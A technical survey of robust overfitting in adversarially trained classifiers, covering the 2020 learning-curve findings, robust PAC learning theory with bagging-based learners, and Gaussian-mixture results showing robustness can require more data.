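# Robust overfitting under ℓ∞ adversarial perturbations: what has been proved

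## What robust overfitting is and what a proof of it must show

Robust overfitting is a failure of generalization in neural networks trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. As training continues, the network keeps improving on perturbed versions of its training examples, but after some point it gets worse on perturbed versions of new ones. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The effect surprised researchers because large networks rarely behave this way under ordinary training. Practitioners commonly train until the network fits every example, and accuracy on new data holds steady or improves. Theorists have since proved many results about why robustness generalizes poorly, often for attacks, models or data that differ from those in the experiments.

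### Perturbed inputs and robust error

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph without moving any pixel value by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

The usual model of such an alteration is an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε, a vector δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. With two pixels at 0.5 and 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the attacker may pick any point in the square from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3). An ℓ2 perturbation of the same radius has Euclidean length at most ε, ruling out the corners of that square, which lie about 0.14 from the centre. This difference grows with the number of coordinates. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs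 in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates, so a corner of its ℓ∞ box lies √3072 ≈ 55 times as far from the centre as the nearest point of the boundary. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

A classifier's clean error is the share of examples it misclassifies without any perturbation. Its robust error is the share it misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. Suppose a network classifies 87 of 100 test images correctly, but for 38 of those 87 it mislabels some point in the box of allowed perturbations around the image. Its clean error is 13 percent and its robust error is 51 percent. The robust generalization gap is robust test error minus robust training error.

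### Adversarial training and its idealised form

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast training for robustness as a min-max problem. On a finite training set it reads

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. Adversarial training alternates between them: perturb each example in a batch, take a gradient step on the weights, then compute fresh perturbations, because the old ones targeted a network that no longer exists.

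For a deep network the inner problem has no closed-form solution, so training methods approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that locally raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each one, clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel whose gradient stays positive reaches that limit after four steps from the original image and stays there. If the gradient changes sign along the way, later steps move the pixel back, which FGSM cannot do with a single step.

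Any error rate measured with PGD is a lower bound on the true robust error, because PGD can miss perturbations that cause errors. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found the final losses tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations, though Mądry and colleagues granted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

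Learning theorists usually replace the whole procedure with an idealised one. Given a class of classifiers, a robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM) returns a member with the fewest robust errors on the training set, however hard that is to compute. For example, consider classifiers on the real line that answer + at or above a threshold t and − below it, with one training example at 1 labelled −, one at 2 labelled +, and ε = 0.3. The threshold 1.1 makes no clean error, but an attacker can push the first example across it, up to 1.3. Thresholds above 1.3 and up to 1.7 make no robust error, so a RERM returns one of them. At ε = 0.6 the ranges around the two examples overlap between 1.4 and 1.6, so no classifier of any kind is robust on both.

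The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single point can receive either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points + and the right one −. Without an attacker, a class is learnable from finitely many examples, whatever the data distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and choosing a member with the fewest training errors is then enough. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) extends this distribution-free framework to learning under attack. In the paper's terms, a RERM is a proper learner because it must return a member of the class. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of several members.

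### Linear classifiers, where the attack has a formula

For a linear classifier anyone can write down the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so that it is right when the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. After a perturbation δ the margin becomes

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + Σⱼ y wⱼ δⱼ.

The attacker controls each δⱼ independently within [−ε, ε]. The j-th term can fall to −ε|wⱼ| and no further, and δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ) attains that value. Adding up the coordinates gives the robust margin

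y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The classifier is robustly correct at (x, y) exactly when this number is positive.

Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.3, −0.4, 0.2) and y = +1. The clean margin is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, so the robust margin under an ℓ∞ attack is 1.1 − 3.5ε. This is 0.75 at ε = 0.1, 0.05 at ε = 0.3 and −0.3 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, the worst perturbation is (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4), which moves x to (−0.1, 0, −0.2), whose inner product with w is −0.3. Under an ℓ2 attack the penalty is ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 2.29ε, so at ε = 0.4 the same point is still classified correctly, with a margin of about 0.18.

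The gap between the two penalties grows with the dimension. A weight vector with d equal entries of 1/√d has Euclidean length 1 and ℓ1 norm √d. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, an ℓ2 attacker reduces the margin by 0.03 and an ℓ∞ attacker reduces it by 1.74. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples in general to this accumulation of tiny changes across many coordinates. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had 1.6 percent error on clean images and 99 percent error under the sign attack at ε = 0.25.

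The formula also removes the inner maximization from adversarial training. For logistic regression, training then minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁))) over the training set. This resembles an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the norm is inside the loss and stops mattering once the margins are large. No comparable formula exists for deep networks, which is one reason so much of the theory concerns linear models.

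### The learning curves of 2020

Rice, Wong and Kolter named robust overfitting and gave the standard demonstration of it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Robust test error fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut, then rose, averaging 51.4 percent over the last five epochs. Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9 percent at the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error to 13.4 percent at the end of training.

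Robust training error kept falling throughout training. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) trained a somewhat deeper Wide ResNet for 200 epochs in a similar set-up and measured 99.57 percent robust training accuracy. By the end, the network classified nearly every training image correctly under attack.

The other datasets showed the same pattern under ℓ∞ attack. "Best" means the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and all errors are in percent.

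| Dataset | ε | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final | Clean test error, best | Clean test error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

The ImageNet row differs from the others. Rice and colleagues continued training a model that others had released, and the final figure fluctuated by almost nine points. Clean error also rose, whereas on the three smaller datasets only robustness worsened. Under ℓ2 attack, robust test error also rose on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 28.4 to 31.1 percent at radius 128/255.

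Changing the training recipe did not remove the effect. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves, but the curves still turned upwards and their best checkpoints were worse. Doubling the network's width lowered the best error to 41.8 percent and the final error to 48.8 percent, but the gap between them stayed nearly as large. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found the best checkpoint of their CIFAR-10 run at epoch 108 of 200. In their runs, the decline was stronger at larger radii and much milder at ε = 2/255.

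Stopping early did help. Picking the best checkpoint by its test error would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used the robust error on those to decide when to stop. With a smaller network, this gave 46.9 percent robust test error, compared with 46.7 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The finding also changed how people judged earlier progress. TRADES, a modified training loss that many had taken for a substantial advance, had a reported robust error of 43.4 percent. Plain adversarial training with the same architecture and the same attack reached 42.3 percent once Rice and colleagues selected its best checkpoint too. Their own slightly stronger implementation of PGD raised that to 43.2 percent, so the measured error depends noticeably on how the attack is implemented. Goodfellow and colleagues had already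 used adversarial validation error to decide when to stop training in 2014, after noticing that it was still changing when clean validation error had levelled off, but they made no general claim about it.

### One name for two things, and a third with a similar name

"Robust overfitting" has two meanings in the literature. Rice and colleagues used it for a decline in robust test performance as training continues. Many theory papers use it for a large robust generalization gap at the end of training, regardless of how performance changed during training. Li and Li use it this way, as does *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024). *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and uses "robust overfitting" only for the decline.

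The gap between robust training and test performance is a larger effect than the decline in robust test accuracy during training. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cited about 96 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set against 47 percent on the test set, two years before anyone named the decline. A network could in principle have a large gap and no decline, for example if its robust training error stayed at 5 percent and its robust test error at 50 percent from epoch 50 onwards. Early stopping undoes the decline but still leaves 43.2 percent robust test error, compared with 13.9 percent clean error. An explanation of one effect may therefore not explain the other.

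Catastrophic overfitting, which is distinct from robust overfitting, is a sudden drop to zero in accuracy against PGD, even on the training data, when the training attack is the one-step FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named it in *Fast is better than free*. In the run that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, the drop happens around epoch 13, and accuracy against FGSM jumps at the same moment, so the network has overfitted to a weak attack. The immediate cause, according to *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), is that the loss abruptly becomes very non-linear around the inputs, and a single gradient step no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

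A stronger attack on the training images exposes this failure. It does not expose robust overfitting, because the network withstands the attack on those images. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255, the collapse disappeared, but robust test error still rose from 53.7 to 59.8 percent by the end of training.

### Six questions to put to a theorem

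How much a theorem explains of the curves above depends on the answers to six questions.

1. Which norm, and which attack? A result for ℓ2 perturbations need not carry over to ℓ∞, as the factor of √d in the linear case shows. Some theorems also restrict the attacker. In Li and Li's analysis of training, for instance, the training attack may alter only the part of the input that carries the label and must leave the background noise alone, whereas PGD on real images changes every pixel.

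2. Which model? Linear classifiers, two-layer networks with some weights held fixed, and infinitely wide networks all permit calculations that a deep Wide ResNet does not. The simplification can remove the very effect in question: Li and Li chose a non-linear network because adversarially trained linear models can generalize robustly in some of the settings that theorists study.

3. Was a low robust error attainable at all? If the classes overlap once perturbed, or the labels are noisy, every classifier has high robust error and training is not to blame. More and colleagues prove a bound where this matters. They consider squared loss, label noise of variance σ², a predictor whose output changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, and perturbations of Euclidean length up to ρ. The robust gap is then at least σ² − (√R + Lρ)², where R is the clean training loss. With σ² = 0.25, R =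 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1 this gives 0.21. With ρ = 0 it gives 0.24, so the gap comes from fitting noise and needs no attacker. Image benchmarks look different. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images lie at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the attack radius of 0.031. They also proved that if classes lie at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is correct under every perturbation smaller than r. The proof uses the full set of possible images in each class and the measurement only a finite sample, so this makes a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 very plausible without proving that one exists, and it leaves open how large a network would have to be or how much data would suffice to find it.

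4. Are low robust training error and high robust test error both proved? A lower bound on the number of examples needed can establish the second and leave the first open. An upper bound on the gap establishes neither, since the true gap may be far smaller. Nor does the first imply the second. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) contains a proof that a two-layer vision transformer, trained adversarially, can drive its robust training loss towards zero and still have small robust test error, provided the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation.

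5. Does training reach that solution? Many networks fit the same training set robustly. Shi and colleagues construct infinitely many with arbitrarily small adversarial training error and good robust generalization, on well-separated data of good quality and for suitable perturbation sizes. Li and Li construct one that fits the training set just as well and fails on perturbed test inputs. Both can exist side by side, so only an analysis of the training algorithm can tell which of them a practitioner will get.

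6. Does the result depend on training time? A theorem about the final weights, or about every minimizer of the training loss, concerns the gap. To account for the decline, a theorem has to compare robust test error at two moments of the same run and show that the later value is higher. For CIFAR-10 it would also have to allow clean test error to fall slightly in the meantime.

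## Sample complexity when nothing is assumed about the data

One possible reason for high robust test error is that 50,000 training images are too few. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. The results in this section hold for every data distribution and depend on the class of classifiers only through its VC dimension d and a related quantity d*. Until 2026 the best known bound could be exponential in d, which left open whether robustness requires far more data than ordinary accuracy. A single RERM can fail no matter how much data it has, but two papers from August and September 2026 resolved this question by taking a vote among many RERMs.

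### Robust PAC learning

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Examples (x, y) with y = ±1 come independently from an unknown distribution. A perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. The learner knows U. U(x) can be the ℓ∞ box of radius ε around x, but the theorems allow any non-empty set. A classifier f makes a robust error on (x, y) if f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x).

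Given a class of classifiers and n training examples, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − β, a classifier whose robust error is at most η above the lowest in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest n that suffices for every distribution. The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the class has robust error zero, and the agnostic case drops this assumption.

Under this definition, f errs at z when f(z) differs from the label of the original input x. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, uses the other natural definition, where f errs at z when f(z) differs from the true label of z itself. She shows that no non-trivial class is then learnable for all distributions, even if the attacker can flip only one bit of the input. This is because the distribution can avoid the inputs on which two candidate classifiers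 disagree, while the attacker can still reach them. The positive results below therefore depend on the first definition, which adversarial training and the usual image benchmarks also use.

### A class on which every proper learner fails

In 2019 Montasser and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension d, which is enough for ordinary learning, is not enough for proper learning under attack, even when d = 1. Their construction starts from a set of inputs, all labeled +, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every subset B of these inputs, they define one classifier that labels one point in the perturbation set of each input in B as − and everything else as +. The points labeled − are never the original inputs, and no two classifiers share one.

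The class of classifiers has VC dimension 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require some classifier to answer − at both, making both points flaws of that classifier, but then no classifier would answer − at just one of them. Yet for every subset of the inputs, some classifier is non-robust on exactly that subset. The sets of robust errors are therefore as rich as possible, although the classifiers are about as simple as a threshold on a line.

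A counterexample for a learner with 100 training examples uses 300 such inputs and only the classifiers with flaws near exactly 100 of them. The distribution is uniform over an unknown 200 of the 300 inputs. Zero robust error is attainable, because one classifier has all its flaws near the 100 inputs that never occur. If the 100 training examples are all different, a RERM returns some classifier with no flaws near them, so its 100 flaws are near the 200 unseen inputs. Half of those inputs occur in the distribution, but the learner cannot determine which half from the data. Averaged over the possible distributions, 50 flaws are near inputs that occur, which gives a robust test error of 50/200, or 25 percent. Robust training error and clean test error are both zero.

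Other proper learners do no better, because every member of the class has 100 flaws. For n training examples and 3n inputs, Montasser and colleagues show that for every proper learner there is a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A larger sample would be enough for any one of these classes, so they combine the constructions for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on into one class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

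Here clean accuracy is perfect, and the robust generalization gap is an extreme case of the large gap seen on CIFAR-10. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls of fixed radius, such as ℓ∞ boxes, but the classifiers are contrived, with isolated flaws whose positions are unrelated to the data.

The impossibility result also requires infinitely many possible perturbations. If each input has at most k of them, a RERM succeeds with roughly d·log k/η examples, a bound that later papers credit to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. An 8-bit CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3072 perturbations at radius 8/255, so log k is about 8,700. On digital images, a RERM can therefore always succeed in principle with enough data, but the guarantee may require thousands of times more data than ordinary learning does. Montasser and colleagues note that some proper learners cannot avoid a factor of log k.

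### The first improper learner and the dual VC dimension

In the class just described, a majority vote among three different classifiers has robust error zero, because no two of them share a flaw and so at least two output + at every point. The class with 300 inputs does not contain this all-plus classifier, so a proper learner cannot return it.

Montasser and colleagues turned voting into a general method. Their bound involves the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class such that, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some input makes the first group answer + and the second −. For thresholds on the line, d* is 1. Given thresholds at 1 and 2, an input of 1.5 makes the first answer + and the second −, but no input does the reverse. In general d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is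 2,047 for d = 10, but it is much smaller for many natural classes. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) gives d* = d for linear classifiers and a polynomial relation for feed-forward networks with threshold activations.

The 2019 learner works in four steps, here for the realizable case.

1. Run a RERM on every subset of the training set of a certain size proportional to d.
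2. Form the set of all perturbations of all training examples. This may be infinite, but many perturbations receive the same answers from all the classifiers of step 1, and one representative of each pattern is enough. The dual VC dimension limits how many patterns there are.
3. Apply boosting, which repeatedly puts more weight on the perturbations that the vote so far handles badly and adds a classifier that errs on less than a third of the weight. Eventually at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every perturbation of every training example.
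4. Thin the voters to a number proportional to d*, while keeping the majority right everywhere on that set.

The resulting vote has zero robust training error, but so did the bad RERM above. It generalizes because a small part of the data determines it. Each voter comes from about d examples, so on the order of d·d* examples fix the whole vote, and the remaining examples act almost like a fresh test set. This argument gives a sample complexity of

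O( (d·d*/η)·log(d·d*/η) + (1/η)·log(1/β) ).

Every class of finite VC dimension is thus robustly learnable, for any choice of perturbation sets. But with d = 10, the factor d·d* can reach 20,470, and the learner needs on the order of n^d calls to the RERM. Nobody knew whether the exponential dependence on d was unavoidable or only a result of the proof method.

### Which classes are learnable at all

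Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the attacker can replace any input with any other, only constant classifiers can be robust, and a single example shows which constant to use, even when the class contains every possible classifier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a quantity that determines whether robust learning is possible for each pair of class and perturbation map.

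One learner uses a graph whose nodes are all datasets of size n that some member of the class labels robustly. An edge joins two datasets if they differ in one example, the labels of that example are opposite, and some point z lies in both perturbation sets. For thresholds with ε = 0.3, an edge joins two datasets that are identical except that one contains the input 1 labelled − where the other contains 1.4 labelled +. An attacker who presents 1.2 could have perturbed either input. The learner must choose a label at 1.2, which amounts to pointing the edge towards the dataset with that label. Each edge pointing out of a dataset marks an example in it on which the learner fails. If all the edges can be directed so that every dataset has few such examples, the learner that follows those directions has low robust error.

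The dimension is the largest n such that, in some part of this graph, every way of directing the edges leaves at least one dataset with outgoing edges at n/3 or more of its examples. The class is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite, and the dimension determines the sample complexity up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding learner is close to optimal for every class and perturbation map, but it is a theoretical device because it ranges over all possible datasets.

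The same paper has a negative result that is more directly relevant to practice. The paper calls a learner local if it has access only to the perturbation sets of its training examples, as adversarial training does. In the paper's example, inputs come in pairs, one labelled + and one −. Each pair has a point z between its two inputs that the attacker can reach from only one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A local learner cannot determine which one for pairs absent from the training data, and for any sample size there is a case in which its robust error is at least 1/6. A learner given the perturbation set of every input needs no examples at all. The class in this example has infinite VC dimension, so the result does not contradict the guarantees for finite d. The result matters less for ℓ∞ boxes, which have the same shape around every input.

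### Why a vote succeeds where one RERM fails

Montasser replaced the 2019 learner with bagging, a method from 1996 that trains the same procedure on many random resamples of the data and lets the results vote. His version draws a number t between n/4 and n − 1, samples t times with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs a RERM on the result. It repeats this on the order of d* + log(1/β) times and returns the majority vote. In the realizable case its robust error is, with probability at least 1 − β,

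O( d/n + (1/n)·log(1/β) ).

The sample complexity is therefore linear in d, and d* affects only the number of voters. The voters can also be trained in parallel, whereas boosting must train them one after another.

The proof depends on when the attacker chooses the perturbation. Against a single RERM, the attacker sees the classifier and then looks for a flaw near the test input. Against a large population of RERMs trained on independent samples, one perturbation z has to fool many of them at once. If a rule φ, fixed in advance, picks one perturbation φ(x) for each input x, then learning to classify φ(x) is an ordinary problem without an attacker, and its VC dimension is still at most d. A RERM is right at every perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x), so ordinary learning theory implies that RERMs are rarely wrong at φ(x) for new inputs. This holds for every fixed φ, including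 the one that picks the point fooling the largest share of the population.

In the class with isolated flaws, every RERM has flaws near a third of the inputs, but no two classifiers share a flaw, so at most one classifier misclassifies any given point.

A practitioner has only one training set, so bagging resamples it instead of drawing new sets from the population. A resample of n − 1 draws from n examples misses a given example with probability at least 1/e, about 37 percent. The predictions of voters trained on resamples that miss an example indicate how the vote behaves on unseen data. Montasser uses this to bound the error on each example of a vote trained without it, and then extends the bound to new examples.

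He also proves that the number of voters cannot be reduced in general. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any algorithm that calls the RERM at most d* − 1 times has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, an algorithm that makes 2,046 calls can fail in this way even with a billion training examples. When there is no attacker, a vote of three is optimal.

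The lower bound relies on a pair of inputs with opposite true labels. Each classifier returned by the RERM gives both inputs the same label, with half of the classifiers answering + and the other half −. A classifier that the RERM has not returned would distinguish the inputs, and the target is almost certainly such a classifier. No rule built from the returned classifiers can therefore do better than guessing on this pair. The proof uses abstract collections of points as perturbation sets, so it does not show that ℓ∞ attacks on images require so many voters. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs.

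### Counting the leave-one-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same realizable rate with a short proof. Their learner, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2, runs a RERM on the resulting subset, and takes the vote over all 2^n subsets.

Suppose some member of the class robustly fits the training set. For each example i, form the vote from the other examples and check whether an attacker can make it misclassify example i. Let q be the number of examples for which the attacker succeeds. The claim is that q ≤ 60d for every n. For each of these q examples, fix one perturbation zᵢ that causes the misclassification.

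*Step 1: many subsets produce many errors.* Example i is absent from half of all subsets. The vote over those subsets is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of their RERMs, and therefore at least a quarter of all 2^n RERMs, err at zᵢ. This is true for each of the q examples, so the average RERM errs at q/4 or more of the fixed perturbations. Let g be the share of RERMs that err at q/5 or more of them. These err at no more than q points and the rest at fewer than q/5, so the average is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. Since the average is at least q/4, g is at least 1/16.

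*Step 2: no single pattern of errors can be common.* Record for each RERM at which of the q points it errs. A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number M of such patterns, at most the sum of the binomial coefficients C(q, j) for j from 0 to d. At least 2^n/16 subsets yield a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so one such pattern comes from at least 2^n/(16M) subsets. But a RERM trained on example i is right at every perturbation of it, including zᵢ. An error at zᵢ therefore means that the subset omitted example i. All subsets with the same pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(n − q/5) of those. Comparing the two counts gives

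2^(q/5) ≤ 16M.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only like q^d, which forces q ≤ 60d.

For d = 1, suppose q were 60. At least one subset in 16 would yield a classifier with 12 or more errors. There are at most 61 patterns, so some single pattern would account for at least one subset in 976. All of those subsets would omit the same 12 examples, but only one subset in 4,096 does, so q cannot be 60. The same argument requires 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(q + 1), which first fails at q = 49, so there are at most 48 errors. The leave-one-out error is therefore at most 4.8 percent with 1,000 training examples and below 0.05 percent with 100,000.

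The argument would fail for a single RERM. The limit on the number of patterns holds only for fixed points, but the attacker could pick a different point near example i for each classifier. In the class with isolated flaws, the number of patterns would then rise from 61 to 2^60.

Because the examples are interchangeable, the leave-one-out count bounds the expected robust error on new data. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri form votes on many initial segments of the data and take a majority of those votes. They also show that random subsets can replace all 2^n subsets, and the number used per segment again grows with d*.

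Their agnostic learner keeps the share of votes for each label and chooses the cut-off on held-out data, instead of fixing it at one half. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, the learner's robust error is at most

R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/β))/n) + (d + log(1/β))/n )

for a universal constant C. Montasser also has an agnostic bound, but it loses logarithmic factors. Setting U(x) = {x} removes the attacker and recovers ordinary learning, for which theorists had already proved matching lower bounds. In the worst case over distributions, then, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the Gaussian distributions of the next section, on which robustness does cost more.

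### How much of this carries over to deep networks

The theorems show that a large robust generalization gap does not necessarily mean there is too little data. Running RERM once can give a bad classifier even when running it many times, using the same data overall, and taking a vote gives a good one. For several reasons, these results do not directly apply to a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee is not useful at that scale. With 50,000 training images, 60d/n falls below 1 only if d is at most 833. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, and a Wide ResNet has tens of millions. The lower bounds are worst-case too, so they do not show that such a network needs billions of images. The proofs are for two classes, but Montasser and colleagues extended their 2019 bounds to more labels by replacing the VC dimension with a related quantity.

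The counting proof requires each voter to be correct on every perturbation of every example it was trained on, but nobody can compute an exact RERM for a deep network. If PGD fails to find some perturbations, an error at zᵢ no longer proves that example i was missing from the subset, so step 2 fails.

It is also unclear whether a single RERM does badly on the classes people use. One RERM is enough for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack, because the sets of robust errors then have VC dimension of order d, a 2018 result of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that Montasser and colleagues cite. For neural networks, the 2019 paper left open whether any specific architecture, perhaps with bounded weights, shows a gap between proper and improper learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner suffices in general if, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class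 agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection dissent. The sample complexity then grows like k·d·log k instead of d. Classes that contain good approximations to their members' majority votes have a small k, and the class with isolated flaws has no finite k.

A vote of networks is itself a larger network, so whether a learner that outputs one counts as proper depends on the class one starts from. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging might be viewed as a form of overparameterization, though they prove no equivalence. Even if the larger class contains the vote, a RERM over that class could return a different network.

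Finally, a RERM has no training time, so these results bear on the gap and not on the decline.

### Experiments with ensembles

Montasser and colleagues recommended bagging and other ensemble methods in 2019, before anyone had proved that bagging works. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already combined bagging with adversarial training and found that this could improve robustness further. Its adversarial training used the one-step FGSM, so its results provide little evidence about networks trained against PGD.

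The closest experiment in the ℓ∞ setting of the learning curves is less encouraging. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained pairs of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, either separately, averaging them only at test time, or jointly, with each training attack targeting the average. They credited the gain in robustness to joint training, not to averaging separately trained networks. The jointly trained pair also beat a single wider network with about the same number of weights.

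This is weak evidence against bagging. There were only two voters, far fewer than the theorems require, and both trained on the same data and differed only in their random initial weights. The theorems depend on voters whose training sets omit different examples. Grefenstette and colleagues also described the robustness of their adversarially trained models as stable throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with the decline that Rice and colleagues measured two years later. Grefenstette's group trained on clean and perturbed images together, which may explain some of the difference.

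Averaging a network's weights over the course of training is similar to ensembling but takes less compute. According to *MEAT* (2024), weight averaging also suffers from robust overfitting, and taking the median instead of the mean reduces it. The median still combines snapshots from one run on one training set.

A direct test would train many networks against PGD on different random halves of CIFAR-10 and then attack their combined vote. Each network would train on only about 25,000 images and would probably be less robust as a result, so voting would have to offset that loss before it could improve robustness overall. The test would also require a full adversarial training run for each network. No such experiment appears to have been published, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open problem whether their method reduces robust overfitting in practice.

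## Distributions on which robustness provably needs more data

Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution, even though it needs no extra data in the worst case. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) proved this for a mixture of two Gaussians, where one example can be enough for low clean error but low robust error requires a number of examples that grows like √d. From here on, d is the number of input coordinates, no longer the VC dimension.

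### Two Gaussian classes and one training example

In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + σg. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries have size about 1, and g is standard Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level a single coordinate carries almost no information about the label, but all d coordinates together carry enough to predict it accurately.

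In an example with d = 10,000 and σ = 6, the entries of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The learner uses the average of y·x over its training examples as the weight vector w of a linear classifier, so with one example, w = yx. On a new input, the clean margin y⟨w, x⟩ averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650. The margin is negative only when it falls more than about 2.7 standard deviations below its mean, so clean error is about 0.3 percent.

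An ℓ∞ attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from this margin. The noise in w nearly cancels in the clean margin, but it adds to ‖w‖₁, which is about 48,500. At ε = 0.25 the attacker subtracts 12,100, more than the average margin, and robust error is 72 percent. On the training example the margin is ‖x‖², about 370,000, so the attack cannot change the prediction. This simple learner therefore shows the CIFAR-10 pattern in an extreme form, with zero robust training error, low clean test error and high robust test error.

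For n examples the robust error of this learner is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

(√d/σ) · ( √(n/(n + σ²)) − 0.8ε ),

where 0.8 stands for √(2/π), and ε = 0 gives the clean error. For d = 10,000 and σ = 6, in percent:

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 72 | over 99.9 |
| 2 | under 0.01 | 31 | 99.8 |
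| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.6 | 80 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 13 |
| 15 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.8 |

The √d also follows from the formula. Robust error falls below one half only when √(n/(n + σ²)) exceeds 0.8ε. This takes roughly 0.64ε²σ² examples, and σ² grows like √d. At d = 100 million and σ = 60, one example still gives 0.3 percent clean error, but 1 percent robust error at ε = 0.5 takes about 740 examples.

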